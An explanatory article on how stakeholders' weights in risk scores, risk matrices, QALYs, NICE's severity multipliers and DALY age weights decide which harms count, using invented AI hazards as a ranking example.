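# How Stakeholders' Weights in Risk Scores Shape Which AI Hazards Get Addressed

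## How weights work in a risk score

A risk score is a number or grade that an organisation gives to a possible source of harm so it can compare sources and decide which to deal with first. Insurers use risk scores to set prices, regulators to decide which products need the strictest rules, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) to decide which dangers to test for before a release. An AI system can cost people money, injure them, discriminate against them or help someone attack them. Ranking all of these together requires weights, which are the numbers or rules that set how much of one harm counts as much as a given amount of another. Different parties would choose different weights, and many scores contain weights that nobody wrote down.

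In safety engineering, a hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a biased hiring tool. Harm is the resulting damage to people, such as a qualified applicant losing a job. Risk is a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. This definition comes from international safety standards, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies to the most capable AI systems.

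The simplest way to combine cost and frequency is to multiply them. A failure that costs $2 million and happens once in twenty years has an expected loss of $100,000 a year, and so does a failure that costs $1,000 and happens a hundred times a year. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, object that a single risk value hides the difference between two such failures, which matters for insurance and for how the public sees a danger.

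Still, the multiplication makes sense here because both losses are in dollars. It doesn't help compare a $2 million loss with forty broken wrists or a thousand wrongly rejected job applications. To rank those together, someone has to put the harm dimensions (the kinds of harm a score counts) on one scale.

### The weighted sum

The usual method is to score a hazard on each dimension, multiply each score by a weight, and add up:

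S = w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + wnxn

Here x1 is the hazard's score on dimension 1, w1 is the weight on that dimension, and so on through all n dimensions. Analysts normally scale the weights so that they sum to 1. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call this formula the additive value model and describe it as the most common model in its field. The US Army used the model to rank about a hundred installations for the 2005 round of base closures. A single number that combines several dimensions like this is called a composite index.

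The ratios between the weights determine how the score trades one harm against another. Suppose a hazard's score on dimension 1 falls by one point. S then falls by w1, and the score on dimension 2 has to rise by w1/w2 points to restore it. The score therefore treats w1/w2 points of harm 2 as equal to one point of harm 1, and this ratio is the implied exchange rate between them. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off in the same terms, as how much an organisation must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. Anyone who uses a weighted sum has set such a rate for every pair of harms in it, including pairs they would refuse to trade off if asked.

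The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) calls methods of this kind "compensatory", meaning that a good result on one criterion can offset a bad result on another. A hazard that injures nobody can therefore rank low in a risk score even if it strips many people of their rights. If a type of harm has a weight of zero, no amount of it changes the score.

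### Four hazards and four rankings

The scores and weights in the following example are invented. Four AI hazards each get a score from 0 to 10 on each of four harm dimensions. The scores already account for likelihood, and every step on a scale is the same size.

| Hazard | Money | Injury | Rights | Mass-scale harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak by a customer-service agent | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
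| Biased hiring screen | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Software that sets warehouse work pace | 2 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Misuse of a model in a mass-casualty attack | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Four parties now weight the dimensions. The insurer's total for the leak, for instance, is 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 6.0. The weights are simplified and exaggerated, and real insurers or regulators vary much more.

| Party | Weights (money, injury, rights, mass-scale) | Data leak | Hiring screen | Work pace | Attack |
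|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | **6.0** | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Regulator | 0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 | 4.1 | **6.0** | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Developer | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | **6.4** |
| Workers | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 2.4 | 3.9 | **6.1** | 2.2 |

If the budget covered only one hazard, the insurer would fix the leak, the regulator would fix the hiring screen, the developer would work on the attack, and the workers would want the pace-setting software changed. They disagree on what to address even though they agree on every score in the upper table. More research on how often hiring screens discriminate would not resolve this disagreement unless it changed the scores greatly.

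The insurer treats one point of financial harm as equal to seven points of harm to rights, while the regulator treats it as equal to a third of a point. This 21-fold difference is almost enough on its own to determine whether the leak or the hiring screen ranks higher. The leak's scores minus the hiring screen's are (5, 0, −5, 1), so the leak ranks higher whenever 5 × the money weight plus the mass-scale weight exceeds 5 × the rights weight. Roughly, stakeholders who weight money above rights fix the leak before the hiring screen.

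Some of these first places would change with a small shift in the weights. If the regulator moved a little more than 0.13 of its weight from rights to injury, the work-pace software would overtake the hiring screen. Recomputing a ranking under other reasonable weights is called sensitivity analysis. The UK government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (May 2024) has a worked case in which an even smaller shift changes the leader. Option A leads option C by 85 to 78.5 under weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, but C leads by 83 to 82.5 when the weights are 20, 60, 10 and 10. Averaging the four parties' weights does not settle the invented case either. The average puts the work-pace software first, while equal weights on the four dimensions put the attack first.

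Someone also has to decide whose weights to use before the score is calculated. The Government Analysis Function guide separates "decision stakeholders", whose preferences the analyst formally collects, from everyone else with an interest, who can offer context and expertise but can influence the result only through the decision stakeholders. For example, warehouse workers in the wider group could explain how the software affects their backs, but their own preferences would have no weight in the score.

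### Why a weight means nothing without a range

A weight multiplies a score, and the score depends on where someone set the ends of the scale. Weights therefore can't be based on importance alone, for example by giving injury a larger weight than money because injury matters more.

Suppose the money scale in the example runs up to $10 million, so that one point is $1 million, and the injury scale runs up to 100 serious injuries, so that one point is ten injuries. The insurer's weights of 0.7 for money and 0.2 for injuries make one point of money equal to 3.5 points of injury. A $1 million loss therefore counts the same as 35 serious injuries, or about $29,000 per injury. If a colleague who worries about larger losses extends the money scale to $100 million and leaves the weights alone, one point of money becomes $10 million but still equals 35 injuries. Each injury now counts as about $286,000,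 as if the insurer's concern for injured people had grown tenfold. To keep each injury at about $29,000, the ratio of the money weight to the injury weight would have to rise from 3.5 to 35.

This is why Parnell and Trainor reject "importance weights" altogether. In their view, the question of how much someone prefers one measure to another is inadequately defined, and such weights have no mathematical definition. The UK *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives the example of buying a family car. Safety is obviously important, but if every car on the list scores about the same for safety, it cannot help the buyer choose, so its weight should be low.

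Swing weighting solves this problem by basing each weight on the swing, the whole distance from one end of a scale to the other. To apply it to risk, stakeholders imagine a hazard at the top of every scale and choose the one dimension they would bring down to zero. That dimension gets 100 points. They then compare each remaining swing with that one, so a drop that matters half as much gets 50. Dividing each figure by the total gives the weights, so swings of 100, 50, 25 and 25 become 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If someone later stretches a scale, stakeholders have to repeat the comparison because the swing has changed.

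People are bad at adjusting weights for range when nobody prompts them. In a 1992 book cited in Baron's *Measuring value tradeoffs* (2000), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney called neglect of range "the most common critical mistake". Baron also describes an experiment from Fischer's 1995 paper, *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. Participants weighed a job's salary, which ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, against its vacation days, which ranged either from 10 to 20 or from 5 to 25. Doubling the range of vacation days should have doubled their weight relative to salary, but it didn't when participants simply stated weights. Swing weights and direct trade-offs brought the change closer to doubling, but it still fell short.

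*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows how weights that ignore the range of prices can change a ranking. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. When the $200 range is stretched over a full 0-to-10 scale, the cheapest car wins with 7.0, against 4.1 and 3.0, although it is no better than the others on fuel economy, performance or style. When the weights are adjusted for the small range, the weight on price drops to about 0.18 and the most expensive car ranks first.

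Monat, however, concludes from the experiments that because people keep returning to their sense of general importance, he would leave their weights alone and fix the scales. The end points would come from experience or aspiration and would not depend on the options under review. This would be practical for AI hazards, because new ones keep arriving and a scale that stretched to fit each one would change every exchange rate. But someone must still choose the end points. Deciding that a score of 10 means $100 million on one scale and 100 injuries on another sets the dollar value of an injury, just as choosing the weights does.

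### Why multiplying ratings misleads

All of this assumed that scores are quantities, but often they are only ranks. An assessor rates likelihood and severity from "very low" to "very high", numbers the steps from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that an ordinal scale shows that "high" is worse than "medium" but not how much worse, so adding or multiplying its numbers has no defined meaning.

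For example, hazard A has low likelihood and medium severity, while hazard B has very low likelihood and very high severity. If the steps on each scale are numbered 1 to 5, A scores 2 × 3 = 6 and B scores 1 × 5 = 5, so A comes first. Krisper also lists a numbering that doubles at each step (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), which keeps the steps in the same order and is no less legitimate. With that numbering, A scores 2 × 4 = 8 and B scores 1 × 16 = 16, so B comes first even though no judgment about either hazard has changed.

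AI developers use such scores too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' published safety policies, quotes one policy that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a score from 1 to 64. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, as that maximum suggests, a hazard of the highest severity that is rare and easy to detect scores 1 × 4 × 1 = 4, while one of the lowest severity that is frequent and hard to detect scores 4 × 1 × 4 = 16.

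Risk matrices have the same fault. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other, and a priority in each cell, such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined their mathematics and found that typical ones can correctly compare only a small fraction (for example, less than a tenth) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Krisper repeats an illustration from Cox that uses a US military standard. One tank leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks count as frequent, but the first gets a medium rating because an ounce is a "negligible" severity, while the second gets a high rating, even though the first tank loses 52.5 pounds a week and the second loses only ten.

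Even a carefully designed risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post on Eight to Late, explains that this happens because points of equal risk lie along curves, while the cells of a grid have straight edges. Cox showed that only one three-colour scheme for a 3×3 matrix meets his conditions for consistency. It has low ratings along the left column and bottom row, a high rating in the top right corner and medium ratings elsewhere. If each scale runs from 0 to 1 in equal thirds, this scheme gives a low rating to a hazard with probability 0.95 and severity 0.30, although its risk (probability times severity) is 0.285. It gives a medium rating to a hazard with probability 0.35 and severity 0.35, which has a risk of about 0.12.

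Risk matrices are least reliable when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) illustrates Cox's argument for this with a 2×2 grid. Both scales are split at 0.5, and frequency equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 is rated medium, although its risk (severity times frequency) is only 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales is rated low, but its risk is 0.14. Every hazard rated medium in this example has a lower risk than every hazard rated low, so a random ranking would be more accurate. Lists of AI hazards probably follow a similar pattern, with frequent small losses and improbable catastrophes.

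It is less clear how often this happens outside constructed cases. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a risk matrix on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Although frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the matrix put the observed hazards in the right broad order. An inversion appeared only after the researchers generated extra data points from a fitted curve. However, the low category grouped together risks that differed a thousandfold. They conclude that a matrix may inform a decision but should not drive it, whereas Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods.

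A risk score that uses quantities still contains weights. To calculate "actual" risks for their test, Vatanpour and colleagues gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and hepatitis B a severity of 1,000. These numbers were judgments, and they make one HIV infection as bad as a hundred hepatitis B infections. Few readers would look for that exchange rate in a severity scale.

### Four places where weights hide

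Weights can sit in explicit numbers, in severity anchors, in threshold rules, or in the choice of what to count.

Weights given as explicit numbers are the easiest to find and dispute. Anyone who sees 0.7 beside "money" can ask who chose it, but the answer means little until they have also seen the scale.

A severity anchor is a description that defines a level on a severity scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a five-level scale with anchors for ten kinds of harm. Its lowest level, "negligible", covers financial losses under $10,000, minor injuries, "noticeable bias" in how a system treats people, and slight irregularities in democratic processes. These anchors include no weights, but an expert who follows them has to rate noticeable bias and a four-figure loss as equally severe, even if they disagree.

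Anchors matter even more when the score isn't a sum. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) presents a rubric for health advice from AI models in which "stop your insulin" anchors the top severity level and a suggestion to try a saline rinse anchors a very low one. The overall risk is the highest severity found in any category, on the grounds that severity is "ordinal, not additive". This respects the limits of ordinal ratings, but it treats a 5 in one category as equal to a 5 in any other, so whoever wrote the anchors entirely determines the ranking. Under the same rule, the hiring screen and the mass-casualty attack in the invented example tie for first place at 9.

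A threshold rule counts a harm only once it passes a set size or falls in a set category. Ziosi and colleagues report that, under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Reducing other risks cannot offset a breach, so harm above the threshold effectively has unlimited weight. Harm below the threshold may not count at all. AI developers mostly base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, which Ziosi and colleagues find poorly suited to risks that performance tests do not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. In the example, a rule to deal first with any hazard that scores 8 or more on mass-scale harm would have all four parties address the attack first, whatever their weights.

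An analyst first chooses which consequences to count. In an example from Troxell and colleagues, an analyst may describe a chemical store as an explosion hazard, a threat to groundwater or a source of chronic exposure. Each description is accurate but leads to a different list of consequences. With AI, the lists differ widely. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compared 65 published classifications of AI risk against 24 types of risk. The fullest classification covered 19 types, and the average covered 8.

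A harm that is missing from the list has a weight of zero, and adjusting the other weights later cannot restore it. Without the mass-scale column, the attack's remaining scores in the invented example are 3, 3 and 1. Either the data leak or the work-pace software will then outrank the attack, whatever weights anyone puts on money, injury and rights.

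## Quality-adjusted life years and the disability objection

A health service with a fixed budget has to choose between treatments that do different kinds of good, such as a drug that adds a year of life and one that relieves years of pain. Health economists compare them with the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which puts length of life and quality of life on one scale. Like the scores in the previous section, the QALY weighs harms against each other, but its weights are public, so anyone can look up how much a given level of pain reduces the value of a year of life. Disabled people and their advocates have examined these weights and have argued since the early 1990s that the QALY puts a lower value on keeping disabled people alive.

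### How a QALY is calculated

One QALY is a year of life in full health. To count QALYs, an analyst multiplies the time a person spends in each state of health by a score for that state, and adds up the results:

QALYs = q1t1 + q2t2 + ... + qntn

Here t1 is the number of years in the first state and q1 is that state's score, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death. Four years at 0.5 come to 2 QALYs, the same as two years in full health.

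In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs to decide which new medicines the National Health Service should fund. It divides a medicine's extra cost by the extra QALYs it produces, both compared with existing care. A medicine that costs £20,000 more and adds 0.8 QALYs therefore costs £25,000 per QALY. Until spring 2026, the usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. NICE also discounts future costs and health by 3.5% a year, so a year in full health twenty years from now counts as about half a QALY.

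The scores start with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) describes. Patients report how much trouble they have with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version, the EQ-5D-5L, offers five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems. The answers form one of 3,125 five-digit profiles, from 11111 for full health to 55555 for the worst state. A table called a value set, which contains the weights, then gives each profile its score.

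Researchers build the table from time trade-off interviews. An interviewer describes a state of health and asks whether the respondent would prefer a longer life in that state or a shorter one in full health. The interviewer varies the lengths until the respondent finds the two lives equally good. A respondent who finds ten years in that state as good as six in full health gives that state a score of 6/10, or 0.6.

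Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults in 2023 for *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026). Each adult valued ten health states, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate values for the rest. The worst state was valued at −0.567, meaning people judged it worse than being dead. A year in that state subtracts more than half a QALY from a person's total.

The older British table, based on interviews from 1993, covered a questionnaire with only three levels per dimension. It subtracted an extra 0.269 if someone reported extreme problems on any dimension, as *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) explains. Few patients can have known about this threshold. At £30,000 per QALY, crossing it lowered the value of a year by about £8,000, on top of the ordinary deduction for the problem itself.

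### Whose preferences count

Under NICE's rules for calculating QALYs, patients (or their carers) describe the patients' health, and a representative sample of the UK public decides how good or bad that health is. One argument for asking the public is that they pay for the NHS and any of them may need care. But most of the 1,200 respondents had presumably never lived in the health states they valued. People who have had a disability for years often rate their lives higher than outsiders expect, partly because they have adapted and partly because outsiders think mainly about what a disabled person cannot do.

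A 2019 report by the National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, discusses alternatives to QALYs, including methods that rely mainly on patients' own preferences. But using patients' ratings would not always help disabled people. Suppose the public scores paralysis of the legs at 0.6 and people who have it score it at 0.8. Switching to the patients' score raises the value of an extra year of life with paralysis from 0.6 to 0.8 QALYs, but lowers the value of each year of being cured from 0.4 to 0.2. The value of a year with any condition and the gain from spending that year in full health instead always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other.

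No one can settle the matter by checking which scores are correct, either. Brouwer points out, in advice on valuing the EQ-5D, that there is no gold standard for the methods or the values they produce.

### The objection

At a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, a year gained in full health is worth £30,000 and a year gained at 0.6 is worth £18,000. A £25,000 drug might cure a fatal infection and give each patient one more year. For patients who return to full health, the drug costs £25,000 per QALY and passes. For patients whose health was already at 0.6 because of a spinal injury, it costs about £41,700 per QALY and fails, although it cured the same infection and added the same year of life.

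A formula on the blog Healthcare Economist (2023) shows where this happens. Suppose patients on the old treatment live S0 years at quality Q0, and patients on the new one live S1 years at quality Q1. In its simplest form, the gain in QALYs is

(Q1 − Q0) × S0 + Q1 × (S1 − S0)

The first part is the improvement in quality of life during the years that patients would have lived anyway. The second part is the added years multiplied by Q1, the patients' quality of life after treatment. If they remain in poor health, each added year counts for less.

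Two other features of the calculation further disadvantage some patients. NICE counts the cost of treating the condition during any added years, so a drug for a disabling disease can fail even if the manufacturer gives it away. If care costs £20,000 a year and patients have a quality-of-life score of 0.6, each added year costs £33,300 per QALY, excluding the price of the drug. NICE's committees may consider a separate analysis that leaves out these background costs, but only alongside the standard one. The calculation also counts a longer life as a loss for patients whose health state scores below zero, so an extra year at −0.567 is worth minus £17,000.

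NICE gives an additional QALY the same weight whoever receives it, except in specific circumstances. But the disability objection is about years of life, which this rule does not weight equally. A person whose quality of life is rated 0.6 needs 20 added months to gain one QALY, while someone in full health needs 12.

### Does a QALY rank treatments or people?

Defenders reply that the QALY is a way to rank treatments, not a judgment of anyone's worth. This is true of many comparisons. If two drugs treat the same spinal condition, both sets of patients start from the same score, and the drug with the larger benefit ranks higher. A low starting score can even help. Raising a patient's score from 0.4 to 0.9 adds half a QALY a year, whereas someone already at 0.9 can gain no more than 0.1. NICE also appraises medicines for groups of patients rather than individuals, so it would normally average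 the spinal-injury patients in the example above with everyone else who has the infection.

But averaging cannot help when the disability comes with the disease. Everyone who takes a life-extending drug for a disabling genetic condition may have a low score, so the drug has to be cheaper to rank equally with one that adds the same number of years for healthier people. The ranking of treatments then depends on who the patients are. The National Council on Disability's 2019 report discusses cystic fibrosis and Alzheimer's disease when it covers British ethical concerns about QALYs. The reply shows that a low score need not express contempt for disabled people, but they can still have less access to life-extending medicine than others would at the same price.

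### What happens if quality of life does not count

Counting years of life and ignoring their quality would remove the bias. Defenders of the QALY point out that this would also disadvantage some patients, because a medicine that relieves symptoms without extending life would score zero. By NICE's figures, about a fifth of its medicine appraisals concern non-cancer treatments that do not lengthen life. Its examples include drugs for migraine, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnoea and plaque psoriasis, conditions that disable many of the people who have them.

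NICE's change of value set in 2026 shows how the two groups of patients compete. The new scores for poor health are mostly higher than the 1993 ones, and the average across all possible states rises from 0.137 to 0.322. This raises the value of a year lived in poor health, which is what the disability objection asks for. Biz and colleagues put the new scores into the models behind 39 past NICE decisions and changed nothing else. NICE summarises the results for three groups of medicines:

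| Type of medicine | Results | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Non-cancer, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Non-cancer, does not extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

Most life-extending medicines became better value, while those that only improve quality of life became much worse value. A migraine drug would go from £22,000 to about £35,000 per QALY if it followed the median change. NICE acknowledges that people with certain chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, because their treatments may look less cost-effective.

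It is uncertain how many patients will lose a treatment. NICE warns that eleven results are a small sample and that many of the QALY gains were tiny, so a modest price cut could bring the ratio back down. It expects no significant harm to access, but bases this partly on confidential prices that outsiders cannot check. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug industry's trade body, ran its own assessment of 71 appraisals. Its article *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports that patients could lose some medicines or face restrictions on them. The ABPI's members sell those medicines, but its findings agree in direction with NICE's.

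NICE confirmed the switch on 27 August 2026, according to Lamb. NICE describes the new scores as a more accurate picture of what matters to people today. The new scores are thirty years more recent, but Biz and colleagues attribute the differences partly to who took part, how the interviewers elicited values and how statisticians modelled the answers. Some pairs of health states also rank in the opposite order in the two tables. If Brouwer is right that there is no gold standard, "more accurate" can only mean that the method was better.

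The results support the defenders' claim that quality of life has to count somewhere, but they do not show that it has to count when valuing the years a treatment adds.

### Equal value for added years

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, tried to separate the two. It had used the QALY as its main measure since it began evaluating drugs in 2014. In December 2018, as O'Day and Mezzio recount, it introduced the equal value of life years gained, now called the evLY. This measure keeps the first part of the formula above, so a drug still gets credit for improving health in the years patients would have lived anyway. It replaces Q1 in the second part with one figure for everyone, so an added year of life counts the same for people with multiple sclerosis or a severe lifelong disability as for healthier people.

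Suppose the common figure is 0.85, and two drugs each add three years of life. Patients spend those years at a quality of life of 0.6 on drug A and 0.8 on drug B, and the drugs are otherwise the same. Drug A adds 1.8 QALYs and drug B adds 2.4. On the equal-value measure both add 2.55, so drug B gets no credit for its patients' better health. PIPC's *Equal Value of Life Years Gained (evLYG)*, a critique from a US patient advocacy group that also opposes the QALY, objects that the measure does not count improvements in quality of life during the added years.

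No adjustment to the formula would fix the problem, because a measure that gives every added year the same value whatever its quality cannot also give value to improving the quality of those years. ICER's *Cost-Effectiveness, the QALY, and the evLY* therefore reports the cost per QALY and the cost per evLY side by side. Whoever pays for the drug has to decide which to follow when the two figures support different decisions.

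The National Council on Disability has published a brief on further alternatives, some of which modify the QALY while others avoid it. One is multi-criteria decision analysis, the family of methods that includes the weighted sum in the previous section. It would give disabled people a chance to argue for different weights, but someone would still have to choose how much a year of life counts against a year of pain.

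### Oregon's list and the American restrictions

Around 1990, years before ICER's measure, Oregon set out to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. A commission would publicly rank treatments, and the state would pay for everything above a line. The first draft, in 1990, ranked them by cost and expected health gain, using quality-of-life scores from a survey of residents, and put capping teeth above surgery for appendicitis. The commission reordered the list, but quality of life still played a part. Pioneer Institute's *The Legality of QALY under the ADA* explains that the ranking took account of whether a treatment could return a patient to a symptom-free state. This criterion disadvantages treatments that save a life but leave a disability in place.

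Oregon needed federal permission for the plan, and on 3 August 1992 the US Department of Health and Human Services refused to grant it until the state changed the plan (HHS, 1992). Its main objection was that the plan would discriminate against disabled people, in violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. In its letter to the state, the department found considerable evidence that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less. The department approved a revised plan in March 1993.

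This did not end Oregon's use of the QALY. In its *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022), the National Council on Disability reported that the state had recently confirmed it was still using the measure, thirty years after the federal government had called this kind of weighting discriminatory. The council also found that the responsible federal agency was not checking state Medicaid plans for use of the QALY.

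Oregon's legislature has since passed a law against using general quality-of-life measures such as the QALY to restrict care, and Disability Rights Oregon's *Landmark Legislative Healthcare Wins for People with Disabilities* celebrates it. COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025) reports that the state also plans to phase out the ranked list from 1 January 2027, which would affect about 1.4 million Medicaid members. Some health-care leaders want to keep the list. Officials will presumably still refuse some treatments after the list is gone, but patients will no longer be able to look up where a treatment ranks.

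Federal law restricts the QALY mainly in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars the government from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what Medicare covers or pays. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 bars Medicare, when negotiating drug prices, from using research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable. Neither law stops researchers from calculating QALYs.

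PIPC's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act* (2025) argues for extending the limits to every federal health programme, including Medicaid. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this in February 2024 on a party-line vote. According to Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House*, critics thought its ban on any "similar measure" was too vague, and a leading Democrat called the bill a Trojan horse against the government's efforts to cut drug prices. A court that read the phrase broadly might also apply the ban to the evLY, even though ICER designed that measure to meet the disability objection.

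Sponsors introduced the current version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025), on 10 June 2025. PolicySoup's tracking page, *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, still listed it in committee in June 2026. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### NICE's severity multipliers

Britain kept the QALY and added more weights. From the late 2000s, NICE multiplied health gains by about 1.7 if patients had less than 24 months to live and the treatment extended their lives by at least three months. In January 2022 it replaced this end-of-life rule with a severity modifier, which depends on how much health patients stand to lose under current care.

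NICE measures the loss in two ways. Absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs that people with the condition can expect to lose, compared with the general population of the same age and sex. Proportional shortfall is that loss as a share of the QALYs they would have expected without the condition. NICE applies the higher of the two resulting weights.

| Multiplier | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
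|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 12 QALYs | Less than 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 12 to just under 18 | 0.85 to just under 0.95 |
| 1.7 | 18 or more | 0.95 or more |

Young patients whose expected QALYs fall from 20 to 5 lose 15, or 75%, and qualify for a multiplier of 1.2 on the absolute measure. Older patients whose expected QALYs fall from 8 to 1 lose 7, but this is 87.5% of their remaining health, so they qualify for the same multiplier. If the ordinary limit is £30,000 per QALY, a multiplier of 1.2 in effect raises it to £36,000, and one of 1.7 to £51,000.

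NICE based the multipliers on its own past appraisals, not on how much more society cares about severe illness. *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, by Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, explains that NICE wanted to avoid extra cost, so it chose multipliers and cut-offs that would keep the average weight per decision about the same as under the end-of-life rule. By that standard the design worked. The average weight was 1.116 when Wailoo and colleagues recalculated past decisions under the new rule, and 1.125 in decisions made after the change.

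Although the average barely changed, different patients can benefit. The end-of-life rule applied almost entirely to people over 40. In the earlier appraisals Wailoo and colleagues examined, every group that lost more than 18 QALYs had a starting age under 20. Of the decisions that met the end-of-life rule, 91% would also qualify for a severity multiplier, though usually only 1.2.

OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, a survey of the public, found that people would start giving priority at a much lower level of severity than NICE does, and would add more weight at almost every level. This is evidence against NICE's multipliers if they are meant to reflect public opinion, but larger multipliers would take money that the NHS now spends on other patients. NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) recommended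 keeping the modifier unchanged and doing more research on public preferences.

The modifier answers the disability objection in some cases. With a multiplier of 1.7, a year at a quality weight of 0.6 counts as 1.02 QALYs, slightly more than a year in full health without the multiplier. But the QALY loss from a stable disability is often below the cut-offs. For example, children who would normally expect 24 QALYs but can expect 16 with a lifelong condition lose 8 QALYs, or a third of the total, so a treatment that extends their lives gets no multiplier.

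### A higher price for a QALY

All these weights affect decisions through the price NICE puts on a QALY, much as safety regulators' decisions depend on the value of a statistical life. That price had been £20,000 to £30,000 since the early 2000s. ABPI's *Benchmarking the UK's cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the UK government announced a rise to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a pharmaceutical trade deal with the United States. The new range took effect in 2026, and NICE applies it to appraisals that were already under way.

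NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year as a result, and says the change is meant to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy. Before the rise, ministers proposed a power to direct NICE on its thresholds. NICE accepted that an elected government should decide overall spending in a tax-funded service. That division of labour is reasonable, but it means a stated weight can change for reasons that have little to do with patients' preferences.

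The higher limits have a mixed effect on disabled patients. At the top of the new range, a year gained at a quality weight of 0.6 is worth £21,000 and a year in full health £35,000. Both values have risen, but the gap between them has grown from £12,000 to £14,000. The higher limits also do not always offset the effect of the new value set. They rose by 17 to 25 per cent, while the median cost per QALY of the medicines that improve life without extending it rose by 59 per cent.

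NICE raises its usual limit most for treatments for ultra-rare diseases, where it can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. It justifies this by the difficulty of developing medicines and gathering evidence for very small groups of patients. Some of these patients are severely disabled, and the higher limit can matter far more to them than the severity multiplier.

### The DALY's age weights

The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures health lost instead of health gained, and researchers use it to compare the harm that diseases cause around the world. They multiply the years people live with a condition by a disability weight, then add the years people lose by dying early. The weight runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. Dying 30 years early therefore counts as 30 DALYs, and living for 30 years with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as 6.

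In the 1990s the DALY also gave different weights to different ages. A year of life at age x counted as

0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

Age weighting made a year at 25 count as about 1.52 years, a year at 5 as 0.68 and a year at 70 as 0.71. The designers reasoned that young adults support children and older people, so others suffer more when young adults fall ill. Critics objected that the formula counted the health of children and the old less than half as much as that of young adults. An archived World Health Organization page, *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs*, calls the principles behind the measure egalitarian. The measure ignores race, income and occupation and gives everyone in the same state of health the same disability weight, though it does treat people differently by age, among other characteristics.

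The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which leads the Global Burden of Disease study, has since dropped the age weights. IHME says it did so, and stopped discounting future health, after facing criticism and consulting philosophers, ethicists and economists. For the 2010 edition, it also replaced disability weights set by experts with new ones based on responses from thousands of people in several countries.

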